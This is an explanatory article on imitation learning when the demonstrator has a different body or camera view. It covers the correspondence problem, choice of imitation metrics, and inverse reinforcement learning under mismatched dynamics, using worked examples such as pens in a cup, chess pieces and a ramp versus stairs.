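# Imitating demonstrators with a different body or camera view

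## What the learner sees and what it has to work out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner acquires a skill from examples of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person, an animal or a robot. The learner then has to accomplish the task with its own body. Sometimes the two share a body, as when a person moves a robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot records its own joint angles and torques (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*). Increasingly, though, the demonstrator is a person on video, and the learner is a machine with different limbs and a different camera.

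The main reason for this shift is the supply of data. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* that robot demonstrations are costly and tied to one machine. Video of people handling objects, by contrast, is abundant. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, puts recent collections of first-person video with tracked hands at 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

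*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with the task of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand will probably scoop up all five and put them in together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to pick up and carry each pen separately. Both finish with five pens in the cup, but the gripper's movements hardly ever match the hand's.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent as acting in a Markov decision process. A state $s$ holds everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions of the pens and cup and the angles of the robot's joints. An action $a$ is a command, such as "move two centimetres left" or "close the fingers". The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores states or actions by how well they serve the task; for the pens,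 it could be the fraction of the five that are in the cup. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing an action. A real robot rarely has access to the full state and instead relies on observations, typically camera images, which show part of the state from one side.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, collects reward, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$, often over thousands or millions of steps. Somebody has to write the reward function. A reward that counts pens in a cup is easy to write, but it stays at zero until the first pen lands, so a beginner has nothing to learn from. A reward for folding a shirt neatly is much harder to define. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017),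 in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, call this need for a hand-written reward one of the major weaknesses of reinforcement learning, and it is a large part of the case for imitation.

Behavioural cloning does without a reward. It dates from the late 1980s, according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, and treats imitation as ordinary prediction. Given a set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded pairs, each a state and the action the demonstrator took there, the learner fits a policy that makes those actions likely:

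$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The known weakness is that errors compound. If the gripper nudges a pen to a spot where no pen appeared in the demonstrations, the policy has no example to follow, and its next action is likely to be worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which followed in 2000, tries to infer the demonstrator's reasons. It looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be close to the best available, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward for pens in the cup explains the video of the hand, but so does a reward for a clear table, and a constant reward explains any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. Several policies can also be consistent with the same demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL resolves this second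 ambiguity by choosing the most random policy that still fits, but it does not resolve the ambiguity among rewards.

### Why both methods expect one body and one camera

The cloning formula above evaluates the learner's policy at the demonstrator's states and actions. This makes sense only if the learner could be in those states and take those actions. The hand's action is a pattern of muscle contractions, which the video does not record and the gripper has no command for. Even if the hand and gripper shared a set of commands, each command would also have to produce the same result in both. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot with a low top speed, which cannot learn a faster robot's behaviour by cloning.

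Although a reward could be about the pens alone, the usual IRL algorithms search for one by comparing the states the learner visits with those the demonstrator visited, which requires one description that covers both. Raw images don't provide it, because a program can tell pictures of a hand from pictures of a gripper by the skin and metal, without regard to the pens. Stadie and colleagues conclude that applying either method directly would require a known mapping between the two agents' observations and actions, and that such a mapping is often hard to obtain. Researchers still conventionally assume that the demonstrator and learner share one setting, but Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) remark in *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* that this is rarely true in practice.

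The term "first-person" causes some confusion because it has two meanings. In older papers, a first-person demonstration is recorded in the learner's own states and from the learner's own point of view. In recent work on human video, first-person (or egocentric) means that the actor wears the camera, while third-person (or exocentric) means that the camera films the actor from outside. Video from a camera on a person's head is first-person only in the recent sense, because a robot that learns from it must still account for a different body and eye height.

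### Two decision processes and one task

Stadie and colleagues stated the problem formally as a pair of decision processes. With $D$ for the demonstrator and $L$ for the learner, and with $\rho$ for the probabilities of the starting states, the two are

$$\mathcal{M}_D = (\mathcal{S}_D, \mathcal{A}_D, P_D, \rho_D, R_D, \gamma), \qquad \mathcal{M}_L = (\mathcal{S}_L, \mathcal{A}_L, P_L, \rho_L, R_L, \gamma)$$

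where $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of actions. The states, actions and dynamics may all differ. The demonstrator acts optimally for its reward $R_D$, which the learner does not know. What the learner has is a record of observations, $o_0, o_1, \dots, o_T$, where each $o_t = C_D(s_t)$ is the image that the demonstrator's camera $C_D$ makes of the state at time $t$. From this it must find a policy $\pi_L$ that does well under its own reward $R_L$, which it does not know either. In many versions of the problem the learner can also practise, and so discover by experience how its own body responds.

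Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, distinguish domains from tasks. A domain is a decision process without its reward, so it specifies the agent and its surroundings but not what the agent should do. A task is a label, such as "walking", that applies across domains. The reward for a task can differ between domains. Kim and colleagues point out that two humanoids of different build need different reward functions to walk.

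The problem cannot be solved from the two processes alone, because nothing in them connects $R_D$ with $R_L$. Even a gripper that sweeps all five pens onto the floor is optimal for some reward. Every method therefore has to add an assumption that connects the two. One option is to assume that a single reward, computed from images of the scene, works for every body, as Zakka and colleagues do. The other is to assume that a correspondence exists, meaning a rule for which of the learner's states and actions match the demonstrator's, and to learn it. Chu and colleagues warn that many correspondences, possibly infinitely many, can fit the same unpaired data. A method is therefore only as trustworthy on a given task as the assumption it adds.

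### The gaps between a hand and a gripper

An agent's embodiment is its shape, joints, sensors, actions and physical dynamics. The embodiment gap is the set of differences in these that stop one agent from copying another directly. It helps to consider the differences separately, because different methods address different parts of the gap. Suppose a camera on a tripod films the hand and the pens from across the table, and the gripper has its own camera on its wrist.

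| Gap | What differs formally | In the pens example |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | The camera $C$: its position and angle | View from across the table; view from the wrist |
| Appearance | The camera image: how actor and scene look | Skin and a sleeve; metal and cables |
| Body shape and joints | The states $\mathcal{S}$ | Palm and five fingers; two jaws |
| Dynamics | The transition probabilities $P$ | Soft fingertips hold a loose bundle; hard jaws let a pen roll out |
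| Action space | The actions $\mathcal{A}$ | Unrecorded muscle movements; commands to move, open and close |
| Timing and strategy | The path a good policy takes through the states | One scoop; five trips |

Changes in viewpoint or appearance affect only what the learner sees. Kim and colleagues observe that if the same robot does the same thing in front of two cameras, each state in one record matches exactly one state in the other, so in principle the learner's problem is to translate between the two records. The first experiments on third-person imitation used cases close to this easy one. Stadie and colleagues moved the camera by about 40 degrees in two of their simulated tasks and changed the colour of a pendulum's pole in the third.

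A change of body is a more fundamental problem than a change of camera view. Robot hands alone differ widely. Pei reports that companies market them with 6 to 42 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and that the leading designs are converging on 20 to 22 that motors drive. A two-jaw gripper has one, the width of its opening. According to Feng and colleagues, such differences mean that any mapping from human to robot turns distinct human motions into the same robot command, and that some motions have no feasible counterpart. For example, whether a person curls three or four fingers around the pens, a gripper can only close.

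Even two robots of the same make can have different dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues mention two that respond differently because one has a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a slipperier floor. A shared command format does not remove the problem. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that two arms may both accept the instruction to move the gripper by a given distance and still behave differently when they touch something. Video does not fully determine forces and contacts, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, so a viewer cannot tell from the film how hard the hand squeezed the pens.

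For timing and strategy there are measurements, on a slightly longer version of the pens task. Zakka and colleagues filmed 93 demonstrations in which a person moved five pens into one cup and then on into another, with bare hands or with a tool. A five-fingered hand took 10.8 seconds on average, tweezers took 27.8 and a pair of quick-grip clamps 38.1. The camera ran at 30 frames per second, so frame 300 falls more than nine-tenths of the way through the average five-fingered demonstration and about a quarter of the way through the average one with clamps. A learner that pairs frames by their number would match a nearly finished task with one that has barely begun. The tweezers could move only one pen at a time, so the order of events differs as well as the speed, and no uniform stretching of the video would line the two up. (Pei also lists timing among the components of the gap, but means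 something else by it: delays and the rate at which a controller issues commands.)

These gaps usually occur together. A moved camera, a repainted pole or a slippery floor can change one thing while the body stays the same, but replacing a hand with a gripper changes the joints, the actor's appearance, the available commands and the physics of contact, and the new strategy follows from those changes. Earlier research still tended to treat the differences separately. Kim and colleagues reported in 2019 that separate solutions existed for dynamics, embodiment and viewpoint, and *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) used the same three categories. *ImMimic* (2025) uses only two, a visual gap and an action gap. Domae and colleagues define the problem more narrowly, as the work that remains when a model shared between robots has to run on a particular one, and they exclude a change of lighting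 on the same robot.

*ART* (2026) gives a recent measurement of the combined effect of the differences between demonstrator and learner. A model of how to act on objects, learned from human hands, drove a two-jaw gripper without adaptation and succeeded in 58.3% of 480 trials. The adapted system reached 86.5%, but it had also learned from robot data, so the 28-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of those differences. It also doesn't show which of the differences lowered the success rate. Still, the result suggests that human experience is useful to a gripper even without adaptation, though much of it is lost.

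*ImMimic* compared human motion with the motion of teleoperated robots and found that simple grippers generally moved more like the human than robot hands with several fingers did, even though those hands look more human. Pei, however, cites a company's finding that a more human-like robot gains more from the same human data. Both findings can be true, because the first is about similarity of motion and the second is about benefit from training.

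### The order of the work

The pens example also shows why a designer has to choose what should match before judging which demonstrations are usable. If the movements have to match, the video is nearly useless, because the gripper can never reproduce the scoop, but if only the effect has to match, five pens in the cup, the same video is a good demonstration.

The next step is to work out whether the person scooped because speed mattered or only because a hand makes scooping easy. The designer can then set aside whatever the learner cannot reproduce, and after that bridge the remaining gaps in viewpoint, appearance, body and timing. The last step is to test the result on the learner's own body by checking what happened to the pens. Burnwal and colleagues describe how a learner that has to put a pen in a box can instead collect its reward by moving to the box without the pen.

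## Deciding what should match: movements, states or effects

A film of a hand scooping five pens into a cup could demonstrate a hand movement, a series of arrangements of pens, or just a full cup. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn developed a vocabulary for choosing between such readings. In *Like Me?* (2001), they proposed mathematical measures of how far a behaviour is from a successful imitation. Such a measure requires a correspondence between the demonstrator and the imitator, and there is usually more than one to choose from, even when both are human. If a person facing you raises her left arm, you could copy her with your left arm or, as in a mirror, with your right. If she unwraps a chocolate without tearing the paper, it is not obvious whether you would still be copying her if you tore it.

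### The correspondence problem

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, state the problem roughly as follows. The demonstrator starts in some state and passes through a series of sub-goals, which can be states, actions or effects. The learner starts in a corresponding state and has to find and carry out actions with its own body that lead through corresponding sub-goals.

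To make this precise, they cut the demonstration into $k$ stretches. Write $s^D_i$ for the state the demonstrator reaches at the end of stretch $i$ and $a^D_i$ for the actions it takes during that stretch, with $s^L_i$ and $a^L_i$ for the learner. The learner should then make this sum as small as it can:

$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((s^D_i,a^D_i),\,(s^L_i,a^L_i)\big)$$

The metric $d$ scores a mismatch, with zero for a perfect match. The granularity $k$ is the number of sub-goals the learner has to match. Effects on objects show up as changes of state.

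Several kinds of copying that psychologists distinguish correspond to settings of $d$ and $k$. The result is mimicry if $d$ counts only the actions and emulation if it counts only the states. In emulation with $k=1$, only the final outcome matters.

A correspondence must also be consistent, meaning that if two agents start in corresponding states and take corresponding actions, they end in corresponding states. It need not cover everything, so a robot without legs can still copy a wave of the arms. It also need not pair things one to one. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn cite dolphins that imitated human trainers by matching the trainer's two legs to their single tail.

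The formula does not specify $d$, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn accept that the choice of $d$ depends on who is judging. They imagine a bird that learns to reproduce the ultrasonic note of a dog whistle. Someone listening without equipment hears nothing, so they cannot tell whether the bird has copied anything.

### A bishop, a knight and the wrong colour

Chess pieces illustrate the choice, because a piece's movement rules restrict it much as a body does. Suppose a bishop slides from a1 to d4, crossing b2 and c3, and a knight has to copy it from the same square. If only the final square counts, the knight can match it in two moves, a1 to b3 to d4. If the squares on the way count too, that route fails because it misses b2 and c3. The knight could visit those squares in order and then reach d4, but it would need at least eight moves, five of which would land on squares the bishop never touched.

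Another bishop, starting on b1, can never finish on d4, because a bishop stays on squares of one colour and d4 is the other colour. But if it has to match the displacement instead, three squares up and three to the right, it can do so in one move, to e4.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, used chess pieces in this way for a series of experiments, and named three levels of granularity. Suppose the first bishop continues from d4 to f2:

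| Level | What counts as a sub-goal | Squares to match |
|---|---|---|
| End-point | Where the demonstrator finishes | f2 |
| Trajectory | Where it stops after each move | d4, f2 |
| Path | Every square it stops on or slides across | b2, c3, d4, e3, f2 |

They also compared three metrics for the distance between the learner and its target square: the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, the straight-line distance, and the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. A square one step away diagonally is at distance 2, 1.41 or 1 respectively. The choice of metric can decide whether a piece moves at all. Moving one step sideways brings a rook closer to that square by the first two metrics but not by the third, so under the third, a rook that moves only when it gets closer stays where it is.

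### How ALICE builds a correspondence

ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments) builds a library that pairs the demonstrator's actions with sequences of the learner's actions.

1. The program turns the demonstrator's moves into a list of sub-goals at the chosen granularity.
2. When the demonstrator makes a move that is new to the learner, a simple search proposes a response, and the program stores the pair. The search is greedy: it picks the move that brings the learner closest to the sub-goal, and repeats this until no single move brings it any closer.
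3. When the demonstrator makes a familiar move, the learner uses a stored response instead of searching again.
4. The program also looks back through the learner's own recent moves, two to four at a time. If some run of them happens to add up to the displacement of a known demonstrator move, it stores that run as an alternative response.

The last step compensates for the greedy search, which considers only one hop at a time. A knight that has to move one square east stays put under the greedy rule, because every hop would take it further away. Yet three hops (two east and one north, one east and two south, two west and one north) add up to one square east. If the knight makes those hops in a row while copying something else, ALICE stores the sequence for later use.

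Granularity also changes the score of the same behaviour. Suppose the greedy knight starts on a1 again, with distance measured in a straight line, but now has to match b2, c3 and d4 in turn. It hops to b3 or c2, one square from b2, and can't get any closer to b2 or c3. It then reaches d4 in one hop. These are the same two hops that were a complete success at the end-point level, but they now satisfy only one of three sub-goals.

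In the main experiments, a queen wandered about the board for 3,000 moves, which the other pieces tried to copy in sequences of ten at the trajectory level. The king and the rook copied it perfectly with the greedy search alone. Without ALICE, the knight reached fewer than 20% of its sub-goals on average and did not improve. With ALICE, it became almost perfect, and the advantage was statistically significant after about 75 sequences. The remaining failures seemed to occur near the edge of the board, where a stored sequence of hops may not fit. When Alissandrakis and colleagues moved the same walk to the middle of a 100-by-100 board, the failures disappeared once the library had filled up.

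ALICE did not noticeably improve the bishop's imitation. The bishop can reach only half the squares on the board, and the greedy search already brought it as close to each target as its moves allow. So although the knight and the bishop both scored badly at first, only the knight had a better solution left to find.

The choice among the three distance measures did not significantly change the scores, although it changed how the copied walks looked. There is less evidence on granularity. Alissandrakis and colleagues illustrated how a copy differs between levels, but they scored only trajectory-level runs.

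### Arms that are too short

The metric made a bigger difference when the same researchers used simulated robot arms. The arms moved in a plane, and the tip of each left a trail of paint. At each step, every joint could turn 10 degrees in either direction or stay still. An action was the set of turns, a state was the arm's posture, and an effect was the stroke of paint, so each could have its own metric. (State here is narrower than in the formula above because it leaves out the surroundings.) The researchers replaced the greedy search with one that proposed random actions, and they dropped the step of looking back through the learner's history.

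In Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, some learners changed size as they learned. One started with links half as long as the demonstrator's and grew to full size over twenty repetitions. It learned the pattern successfully under the action metric, because a short link can turn by 10 degrees as well as a long one. Mismatched arms did very poorly under the effect metric, because a short arm cannot paint strokes as long as the demonstrator's.

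In Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, the middle link of the learner's arm shrank to half its length over ten attempts. With the action metric, the arm painted a smaller version of the pattern, while with the state metric it tended to preserve the pattern's shape. These comparisons are based on pictures of the trails rather than scores. Whether the smaller version is a success depends on the pattern's purpose. It would do for a gesture, but not for a line that has to run from one end of a board to the other.

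*Synchrony and Perception in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2003) concludes that no metric is better than the others in all cases. The same paper describes a two-jointed arm copying a three-jointed arm, and another three-jointed arm copying the two-jointed one, all using the action metric. The last arm's pattern was closer to the original than the middle arm's, even though the last arm had seen only the middle one. An imperfect copy can therefore still carry enough of the movement for a better-suited body to recover it.

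These experiments also show why the problem statement includes the phrase "from a corresponding starting state". In ten runs with arms of the same build, a learner that returned to the starting posture after each repetition improved steadily. A learner that began each repetition where the last one ended drifted away from the demonstrated postures, so it had little chance to correct its mistakes.

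### One demonstration and several right answers

Effects can match in several ways, so matching them is less simple than it sounds. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues show this in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms* with JABBERWOCKY, a system that records a person moving three blocks on a 50 cm square surface. Sensors on the blocks track their positions and orientations, and the system does not use the person's arm movements. It places a sub-goal wherever a block changes direction or orientation by more than a set threshold. It uses these sub-goals to work out how the blocks should move in the learner's workspace, and only then converts the result into commands for a particular robot.

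Suppose the person slides a block from the point (10, 10) to (30, 10), in centimetres. In the learner's workspace somebody has turned the whole layout half way round, so that the same block starts at (40, 40). Three of the system's metrics then give three targets:

| Effect metric | What has to match | Where the learner's block should go |
|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | The distance and direction of the slide | (60, 40), which is off the surface |
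| Absolute position | The final point on the surface | (30, 10) |
| Relative position | The final arrangement with the other two blocks | (20, 40) |

Orientation involves a similar choice. The imitator can turn its block by the same angle as the demonstrator did, or turn it to face the same way as the demonstrator's block.

In *An Approach for Programming Robots by Demonstration*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues (2005) compared two metrics, relative position and relative displacement, using a single recorded demonstration and four new starting layouts. With relative position, the simulated robot kept the blocks' arrangement, and the trails turned with the layout. With relative displacement, blocks ran into each other or the edge of the surface in three of the four layouts. When this happened, the system pushed the block as far as it would go and then continued with the rest of the task.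 Even where nothing got in the way, the two metrics produced visibly different behaviour, and the researchers count both as successful.

Even when a learner only has to reproduce effects, its body limits which effects it can match. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects*, Alissandrakis and colleagues sent one demonstration to two simulated platforms, an arm above the table and a set of three small wheeled robots that each represented a block. Both could follow the blocks' routes, but the wheeled robots could not match the blocks' orientation while moving because they have to face the way they drive. The researchers therefore left orientation out of their metric.

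### Making the choice

Matching effects is enough when someone who arrived afterwards could tell from the objects whether the task had been done. Alissandrakis and colleagues give the example of a person who opens a cupboard, takes something out, closes the cupboard and puts the object on a table. The imitator can ignore which hand the person used, how they held the object and how they walked across the room. Most household jobs are like this, and so is the task with the pens. Zakka and colleagues assume that an image-based reward works for every body, and that reward also matches effects because it scores the scene.

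In dance and sign language the movement is the task. Nothing in the room has changed when a dance is over. In a sign language the shape, position and motion of the hands carry the meaning, so a robot with a two-jaw gripper cannot form most signs, however well it moves its arm. For tasks like these the designer needs a correspondence between bodies. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, write one as a table of weights $C$, in which each entry gives the influence of one of the demonstrator's joint angles on one of the learner's. If $S^D$ lists the demonstrator's joint angles and $S^L$ the learner's, the mismatch in posture is

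$$\mu=\sum_j \left|\,(S^D C)_j - S^L_j\,\right|$$

where $j$ runs over those of the learner's joints that the table covers. A weight of minus one reverses a movement, and a row of zeros leaves one of the demonstrator's joints out. With one such table, a person's arms and legs drive the four legs of a simulated robot dog. With another, the right arm moves the dog's head and the left arm its tail. The researchers filled in these weights by hand, whereas later algorithms learn correspondences from data.

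Many tasks fall in between. Alissandrakis and colleagues describe a robot that learns to paint walls by watching a decorator. It could repeat each brush stroke, or it could throw a bucket of paint at the wall and aim for the same even coverage. Copying the strokes is too strict if the robot's brush is wider than the decorator's. But a metric that measures only the wall would give the bucket method a perfect score even if paint also landed on the windows and carpet. They suggest including the windows and floor in the metric, which would still be a metric on effects.

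A metric that is too loose gives good scores to results nobody wants. If the metric is too strict, practice does not reduce the error, as with the bishop. But a persistent error does not always mean the metric is too strict, since the knight without ALICE was also stuck. Before relaxing the metric, the designer should check whether any sequence of the learner's actions would satisfy it. If none would, the demonstration is infeasible at that level and needs separate treatment.

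The hardest mistake to notice is choosing the wrong effect metric when several happen to agree. Relative displacement, absolute position and relative position all require the same motion if the learner's objects start exactly where the demonstrator's did and the learner moves them in the same order. A robot with the wrong metric can pass every test in that layout and fail as soon as someone shifts the table, so it is worth moving the objects before the first test.

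In the JABBERWOCKY experiments, the researchers chose the metrics in advance. They intended a later module to work them out from the demonstration and its context, but Alissandrakis and colleagues warn that there might not always be a single correct choice.

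## Separating what the demonstrator wanted from what its body allowed

A wheeled delivery robot has to get from the pavement to a raised entrance. The stairs would take three moves, and the ramp beside them takes six. The robot takes the ramp while a legged robot watches to learn the job. The job may include keeping off the stairs, in which case the legged robot should keep off them too. Or the wheeled robot may have taken the ramp because wheels can't climb stairs, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot with legs.

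Choosing a metric does not settle this, because even a learner that only has to match effects must know whether staying off the stairs is one of the effects to match. The learner can use IRL to find out, by inferring a reward from the demonstrator's choices. But a choice is informative only relative to the alternatives the demonstrator had, so the learner has to compare the path with others the demonstrator could have taken, not with those the learner could take.

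### The probability of a path

Many IRL algorithms assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, meaning that it usually takes good paths and sometimes takes worse ones. If a path $\tau$ runs through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ by way of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, a common formula for its probability is

$$\Pr(\tau \mid R)=\frac{1}{Z}\;\rho_D(s_0)\prod_t P_D(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

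The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better path, and $Z$, the sum of the same expression over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this formula, with $\beta=1$, as the assumption behind maximum-entropy IRL.

The demonstrator's dynamics $P_D$ enter in two places. They give a path probability zero if it includes a move the demonstrator's body cannot make. They also determine which paths count towards $Z$, and this is where a learner goes wrong if it uses its own dynamics instead. When every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to a share:

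$$\Pr(\tau\mid R)=\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'\in F_D}\exp(\beta R(\tau'))}$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the path and $F_D$ is the set of paths the demonstrator could have taken.

### The ramp and the staircase

Suppose each step costs 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the learner is considering two rewards. Under one, stairs carry no extra cost. Under the other, using the staircase costs an extra 5, for a total of 8. If the learner wrongly assumes that the wheeled robot could climb, it calculates the probability of the ramp as

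$$\frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-3}}\approx 0.05 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6}+e^{-8}}\approx 0.88$$

| What the learner assumes | Ramp, if stairs cost nothing extra | Ramp, if stairs cost 5 extra | Evidence for a dislike of stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator could climb | 0.05 | 0.88 | About 19 to 1 |
| The demonstrator could not climb | 1 | 1 | None (1 to 1) |

With the true dynamics, the ramp was the only route, so the trip is no evidence either way.

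The mistake makes the legged robot take the ramp instead of the stairs. If it began by considering the two rewards equally likely, it now assigns 95% probability to the one in which stairs carry the extra cost. The staircase's expected cost is then about 7.7, compared with 6 for the ramp. Without the false evidence, the expected cost would have been 5.5, and the robot would have climbed the stairs. More data makes the error worse, because a second trip up the ramp by the demonstrator raises the ratio to about 345 to 1. The ratio also depends on $\beta$. After a single trip, it is about 400 to 1 if the learner assumes the demonstrator chooses more reliably ($\beta=2$), but only 1.3 to 1 if it assumes the choices are almost random ($\beta=0.1$).

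A learner can also infer too little from a demonstration. Suppose a wheeled robot watches a person walk up the ramp when they could easily have climbed. If the robot judges that choice by its own options, the ramp was the only route, so it learns nothing, even though the choice was evidence of 19 to 1. A gripper can make the same mistake with the pens. If it finds it hard to hold five at once, it might conclude that the person who scooped them up was keen for them to arrive together.

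A learner that knows the demonstrator's options still needs a feasibility score to judge whether it can follow the path itself. Working out those options also requires knowing the demonstrator's dynamics, which a video may not reveal. Cao and colleagues show how to estimate the dynamics by counting how often each action leads to each state, but the counts converge only if the demonstrator tries every action in every state many times. A sensible wheeled robot never tries to drive up stairs, so the learner has to be told that wheels can't climb them.

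### Wrong assumptions about the options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the general form of this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They call the options a person chooses from a choice set. In their opening example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts, but a shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging, so she buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

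In their simulations, a person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred the person's reward using either the right choice set or a wrong one. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, because the robot's belief about the reward often did not shift enough to change its route. The average loss was 2.06, and the worst 24.7, when the best route was only in the robot's set and the person's set also had routes missing from the robot's. The average was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's routes and some extra ones, including the best.

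The largest losses came when the robot inferred the reverse of what the person wanted. If the person's route is the worst one in the robot's assumed set, the robot infers that the person wanted whatever made it bad. In one example, the person had two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed she could also have taken shorter and safer routes, so it inferred that she preferred lava and longer routes.

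Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should assume a large choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. That advice is risky when the bodies differ. The error with the ramp came from assuming that the robot could take the staircase when it could only take the ramp, which made the ramp the worst route in the assumed set. The opposite mistake, leaving out an option the demonstrator had, can at least be detected if the demonstrator takes that option. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on some safe behaviour.

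### How much the wrong dynamics can cost

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much worse one standard algorithm can perform when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. The learner knows its own dynamics but not the demonstrator's. It looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did, and for the corresponding reward. The researchers considered rewards that depend only on the state, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics.

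They measure the mismatch by the state and action for which the two agents' outcomes differ most:

$$d(P_L,P_D)=\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_L(s'\mid s,a)-P_D(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

This distance runs from 0 to 2. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy the learner would get from a demonstrator with the learner's own dynamics, and $\pi_2$ the one it gets from the actual demonstrator. If $V$ is the expected total of discounted true reward when the learner follows a policy, and $R_{\max}$ the largest size of the reward in any state, then

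$$\big|V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d(P_L,P_D)$$

An example from the same paper shows how this loss arises. An agent chooses once between two actions and then stays where it lands, earning 1 per step in the good state or −1 in the bad one. The second action always leads to the bad state. The first always takes the learner to the good state, but it sometimes fails for the demonstrator, say 10% of the time. The demonstrator always chooses the first action, so it ends up in the bad state 10% of the time. The learner has to match how often the demonstrator is in each state, and its own first action never fails, so it chooses the second action 10% of the time, copying the demonstrator's failures as if they were intended.

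With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the learner's return from 9 to 7.2. Both the loss and the bound grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the bound here is 18, the full gap between the best and worst possible returns. The bound is even less useful when the learner lacks an ability. If a command to climb takes one robot to the landing and leaves the other at the bottom, the mismatch is 2, and with the same discount factor the bound is ten times the largest possible loss. The bound is informative only for small differences, such as a slightly slippery floor.

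Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy in which, during training, an opponent takes control of the learner with a small probability and makes the worst available move. In the example, an opponent that interferes 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner's own policy can choose the good action every time and the loss disappears. The researchers tested this in five simulated grid environments, where the demonstrator's moves failed to go as intended up to 20% of the time. The ordinary algorithm got worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust version, trained with the opponent, stayed close to the best possible policy. The robust version sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one when the demonstrator's moves were reliable. The comparison favours the robust version somewhat, because the researchers reported its results at the opponent strength that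 performed best. In practice, a designer would have to choose the strength from a rough estimate of the mismatch.

### What a second body adds

Even a learner that knows the demonstrator's dynamics exactly cannot recover the reward from one demonstrator. Cao and colleagues work out what remains unknown for an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, with weight $\lambda$. Suppose the learner knows such an agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

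$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes that policy optimal, and $v(s)$ is then the value of being in state $s$, counting everything that follows. The policy reveals nothing about $v$, so one number per state stays free. The reason is that an action can be attractive for what it earns immediately or for where it leads. A robot that always turns down the same corridor may have a reward for being in the corridor or for reaching the charger at the end.

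A second demonstrator helps if it has the same reward but the same command takes it somewhere else. The immediate reward for the command stays as it was while its consequences change, so a difference in behaviour shows how much the consequences mattered. In mathematical terms, both demonstrators give an expression for the same $R(s,a)$, and setting the two equal gives

$$\Big[v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')\Big]-\Big[v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s')\Big]=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}$$

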